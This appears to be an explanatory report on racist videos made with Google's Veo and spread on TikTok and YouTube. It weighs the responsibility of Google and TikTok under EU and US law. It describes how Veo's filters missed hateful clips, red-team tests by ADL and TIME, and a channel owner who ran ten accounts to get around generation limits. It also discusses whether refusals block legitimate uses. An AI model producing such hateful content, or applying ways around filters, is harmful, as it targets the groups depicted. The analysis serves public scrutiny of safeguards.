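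On 14 August 2026, Google introduced a setting that lets users switch off visible watermarks on images, videos and music, according to Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026). Users had been asking for this. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) adds that the setting also covers Flow, but is unavailable in countries such as China where the law requires a visible mark. Josh Woodward, the Google executive in charge of Gemini and Flow, described the change as a balance between creative control and safety, since SynthID and Content Credentials stay in the files.

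The change came 12 days after Article 50 took effect and appears compatible with it. The Act requires the company behind a generator to make its output detectable by machines, while the person who uses the generator to make a deepfake must disclose it to viewers.

Investigators can still trace a clip, and one part of this is easier than in 2025 because anyone can now upload a file to Gemini and ask whether it contains SynthID. But they have to suspect the clip first and check it individually, which someone scrolling through TikTok will not do. If the creator has switched off the mark, the viewer depends on the creator or TikTok to add a label.

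## Who was responsible, Google or TikTok?

Google and TikTok each had a chance to stop the racist videos, and should have done so under their own rules. Google could have refused to generate many of them, and TikTok could have removed them all or at least stopped recommending them. EU law puts more of the duty on TikTok, while US law requires very little of either company.

### What each company could see and do

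Google had the prompt, the finished clip with its sound, and the account that paid for it. It could refuse the request, withhold the clip or suspend the account, but it could not know what caption the user would later write or how viewers would react. TikTok had the clip, the caption, the comments and the viewing figures, but not the prompt. It could delete the video, ban the account, or leave the video up and keep it out of the For You feed.

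According to Google Cloud's documentation for business customers, Google filters both Veo prompts and the finished videos for harmful material. A user whose prompt fails gets an error message. A customer who receives fewer clips than requested can infer that Google withheld the rest. One of the filter categories is "Hate".

Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* says the company developed Veo to follow requests as closely as possible, because a model that refused everything would break no rules but would be useless. The report names hate content as a foreseeable misuse. Google tested Veo with prompts designed to provoke such content and found that its safeguards reduced violations, but the report gives no figures. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), published three days after the release, adds that testers found breaches of Google's content policies and that the company dealt with "specific issues"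 before launch, but it doesn't list them.

### Why a filter can miss a racist video

In the budget-airline clip, monkeys climb around a plane while a smoke alarm chirps. A prompt for that scene would not have to mention race. The caption and comments, which Google did not have, turned it into a statement about Black people. Whitwam (2025) made a similar point in *TikTok is being flooded with racist AI videos*, an article for the technology site Ars Technica that blamed vague prompts and the model's failure to understand tropes such as monkeys standing in for people.

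Google knew about a version of this problem. Its technical report gives the example prompt "image of a pig", which is harmless until someone pairs it with a video of a person from a marginalized group. During development, Google therefore used a classifier that considered text and video together. Such a classifier can catch a degrading match between a prompt and a clip, but not one that a user creates later by adding a caption on TikTok.

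The restaurant clip is harder for Google to filter. Monkeys, watermelon and fried chicken are each harmless, so a filter that checks a prompt for hateful words may find nothing. But together in the finished clip, they draw on one of the best-known anti-Black stereotypes in the United States. A filter that checked the whole scene might have caught the clip.

Google has no such excuse for the most popular clip, the one with the two police officers. Unless the creator dubbed the officer's line about seeing a Black person, Veo generated both the words and the violence. Media Matters describes another clip, with 2.1 million views, in which an officer uses a watermelon on a fishing rod to lure a Black woman. These two clips and the concentration-camp diary are recognizably racist or antisemitic without a caption, and together they account for 17.3 million views, more than half of the total in the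 July article.

Whitwam tried a few simple prompts and found it easy to reproduce elements of the TikTok videos, but did not say which ones. ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, ran a larger test for *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. Its analysts gave 50 hateful or extremist prompts to four models between 11 August and 6 October 2025. Veo 3 refused 10, OpenAI's new Sora 2 refused 30, OpenAI's older Sora 1 refused none, and a model from the company Hedra refused two.

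Some of the prompts used coded language that a filter could easily miss, but others were explicit. Veo 3 made a video of a Jewish man with fangs drinking blood, a reference to the medieval myth that Jews use blood in rituals, from a prompt that asked for almost exactly that. It refused a prompt that alluded to the Sandy Hook school shooting.

The gap between Veo 3 and Sora 2 suggests Google could have blocked more prompts, but it may overstate how much better OpenAI's safeguards were. ADL had shared some of its prompts with OpenAI after an earlier test, and Sora 2 refused several of those. ADL also reported no results for harmless prompts, so its test doesn't show how many legitimate requests a stricter filter would block.

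### What Google promised, and how it replied

Google stated on Veo's website that it blocked "harmful requests and results". Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also forbids users to generate or distribute content that facilitates hatred or hate speech, though the company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. According to Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, and users who repeatedly violate the policy can lose access to its AI tools or their whole Google account. The page's examples of misuse include fraud and child abuse material but not hate speech, though the list isn't meant to be complete.

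Reporters had tested these safeguards before Media Matters published its article. TIME's *Google’s Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025), published in June, describes how they used the model to make realistic clips of a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple, an election worker shredding ballots and Chinese researchers handling a bat in a laboratory. Veo 3 blocked many other prompts, especially those about migrants or violence. It wouldn't show a fictional hurricane, on the grounds that viewers might panic, and it generally wouldn't depict recognizable public figures.

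The harm a clip can do may depend on its context, as one of TIME's Veo 3 clips shows. Days after Veo 3's release, a driver injured more than 70 people in a crowd in Liverpool, and the police quickly announced that he was white to prevent rumors about migrants. TIME then asked Veo 3 for the aftermath of a car crash in Liverpool with a brown-skinned driver, and it produced a Black man getting out of a car surrounded by police. The prompt contained no insult, but with a misleading caption the clip could have fed the rumors that the police were trying to prevent.

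Google told TIME that it had clear policies to protect users from harm and would start adding a visible watermark. TIME was mainly testing whether Veo could deceive people, which a watermark addresses, but it doesn't address racist content.

Google does not appear to have answered the Media Matters report directly. It did not immediately respond to The Verge, and Whitwam had heard nothing by publication. Its later replies to other reporters were general. In October, it told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had clear policies and that its tools would keep getting better at reflecting them. When Axios asked about racist AI videos in December, a spokesperson pointed to the use policy. Google did not explain in any of these replies why Veo had made the clips, or say whether it had suspended anyone for making them.

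### When Google was also the distributor

Google owns YouTube, so it sometimes controls both the generator and the platform. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* describes "Woman Shot A.I", a channel that opened on 20 June 2025, posted 27 videos with a Veo watermark and got more than 175,000 views. YouTube removed the channel after 404 Media asked for comment.

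Landymore reports in *YouTube Removes Disturbing AI Slop YouTube Channel* that the channel's owner let subscribers vote on the next victims, and that one of the options contained a racial slur. In a public post, the owner complained of paying about $300 a month per Veo account and mentioned having ten accounts to get around the limits on how many clips each could make.

In this case, Google had the prompts, the clips and the payments as well as the channel's titles, polls and audience on YouTube. Several titles plainly described women being shot, but the channel stayed up until a reporter asked about it. YouTube then removed it because the owner had returned after an earlier ban, not specifically because of the violence. A Google spokesperson said that its AI tools "are built to follow the prompts a user provides." The Independent's *Graphic AI videos of women being murdered seen by thousands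 of people* reports that Google did not answer when asked how many such videos it knew its AI had made.

Google owns both Veo and YouTube, so its failure here can't be explained by another company holding half the information, although the Veo and YouTube teams may not share what they know. One channel also doesn't show how often Google catches such material, because the channels it removes without prompting rarely make the news.

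### Who should have stopped the videos?

The main argument for putting the responsibility on Google is that if Veo doesn't generate a video, nobody can see it on TikTok or copy it to YouTube or any other platform. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told The Independent that the videos of shootings were the kind of thing that happens when companies launch products without investing in safety first.

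Refusals can block legitimate uses, however. A history teacher might want a scene of Ku Klux Klan violence, and Google may not be able to tell from the prompt alone whether the user is a teacher or someone who finds the scene funny. Users Google refuses can also try a more permissive generator, as the ADL results show. This was a weaker argument against refusals in June 2025, when Veo 3's ability to generate speech still set it apart from rivals such as Sora.

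TikTok's responsibility comes mainly from its recommendations. A racist clip does little harm if it stays on its creator's phone, and it takes something like the For You feed to give it a mass audience. TikTok also had the captions and comments, which Google lacked. It receives too many uploads to review them all promptly, but its system can send widely viewed videos to a moderator, so the volume is a poor excuse for missing the most popular clips. To its credit, TikTok had banned over half of the accounts before the article appeared.

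The users who had the ideas and posted the videos deserve most of the moral blame, since only they knew for certain what they meant. Google's policy places its prohibitions on users, and its remark about following prompts also suggests that they are responsible. But blaming them does little to stop the videos. The owner of the YouTube channel came back after a ban, and in the United States most people who post such clips risk nothing worse than losing an account.

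The most defensible way to divide responsibility is by what each company could see and control. Google should answer for clips that are racist in themselves, and TikTok for everything it recommends, including clips that are racist only because of their captions. The risk of sharing responsibility is that each company can blame the other. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Bureau that nobody was being held accountable and that platforms had abdicated responsibility for the harm their content caused.

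If TikTok reported abusive Veo clips to Google, Google could improve its filters and perhaps trace the accounts behind them. The two companies do not appear to have such an arrangement. Google's help page on enforcement lists no channel for reports from other platforms, and journalists and campaigners have done the reporting instead. The closest example is ADL's exchange with OpenAI. OpenAI's newer model later refused several prompts that ADL had shared, though ADL did not establish that its report was the reason.

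### EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, these platforms must identify, assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to people's fundamental rights. They must also enforce their own terms, which for TikTok include a ban on hate speech.

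The DSA requires TikTok's measures to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, but does not prescribe particular ones. One racist video with millions of views therefore does not prove a breach. A regulator would have to show that TikTok's overall handling of the risk was inadequate.

The same duty applies to Google as the owner of YouTube, but not as the developer of Veo. Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to mark AI output but not to refuse hateful requests, so a racist clip with a working SynthID watermark could satisfy it.

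Courts may still hold developers liable under other laws. In 2026, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI-written search summaries contained false claims about two publishers, according to the blog Techdirt. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. But Google published those summaries itself, whereas users chose to post the Veo clips.

### US law

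The First Amendment protects most racist speech from government punishment. Narrow exceptions include true threats and incitement, but speech counts as incitement only if it is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. Even the jokes about driving into protesters would probably not qualify. The amendment also makes it hard for the government to order TikTok to remove lawful videos, but it does not stop private companies from refusing to make or host them.

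Section 230, a federal law, generally protects TikTok from private lawsuits over videos that others post. Under the law, an online service isn't treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. Reason gives the example that if a user defames someone on Facebook, the user is responsible and Meta is not. For companies like Google, the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is an open question whether a model's output counts as someone else's information or as the company's own speech.

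A federal judge in California ruled on a similar question on 24 March 2026, in two cases about investment scams advertised on Meta's platforms, which Goldman (2026) compares in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. In *Bouck*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the false text and images, and the judge ruled that Section 230 did not protect that content. In *Suddeth*, he dismissed under Section 230 a complaint that Meta's algorithms had amplified ads created by scammers. Both rulings addressed the plaintiffs' allegations, which had not been proved. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, reports that the *Suddeth* dispute was still going in August, when Meta again invoked Section 230.

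By this reasoning, Section 230 would protect TikTok for recommending a racist video but might not protect Google for generating it. Other courts may disagree about TikTok. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after attempting a dangerous challenge. A federal appeals court treated the app's recommendations as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover, according to AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability.

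Google's position would depend partly on the prompt. Goldman suggests that Section 230 may not cover new material that a model generates, as opposed to material that it repeats from the user. If the user wrote the police officer's line, Google could argue that the hateful part came from the user, but it would be harder to excuse its filter for missing explicit words. If the prompt was vague, the filter's failure would be easier to excuse, but Google's legal defense would be weaker because Veo supplied more of the content. No court appears to have ruled on a hateful clip from a video generator.

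Companies may also find it harder to end such lawsuits early. In August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt criticized the ruling because he saw quick dismissal of bad cases as the law's main benefit.

But a plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still needs a valid claim. The investors in *Bouck* got past it, but in June the judge dismissed their case because federal securities law barred it. People insulted by the TikTok videos would face a more basic obstacle, because American defamation law generally requires a false statement about an identifiable person and most of the clips mock whole groups.
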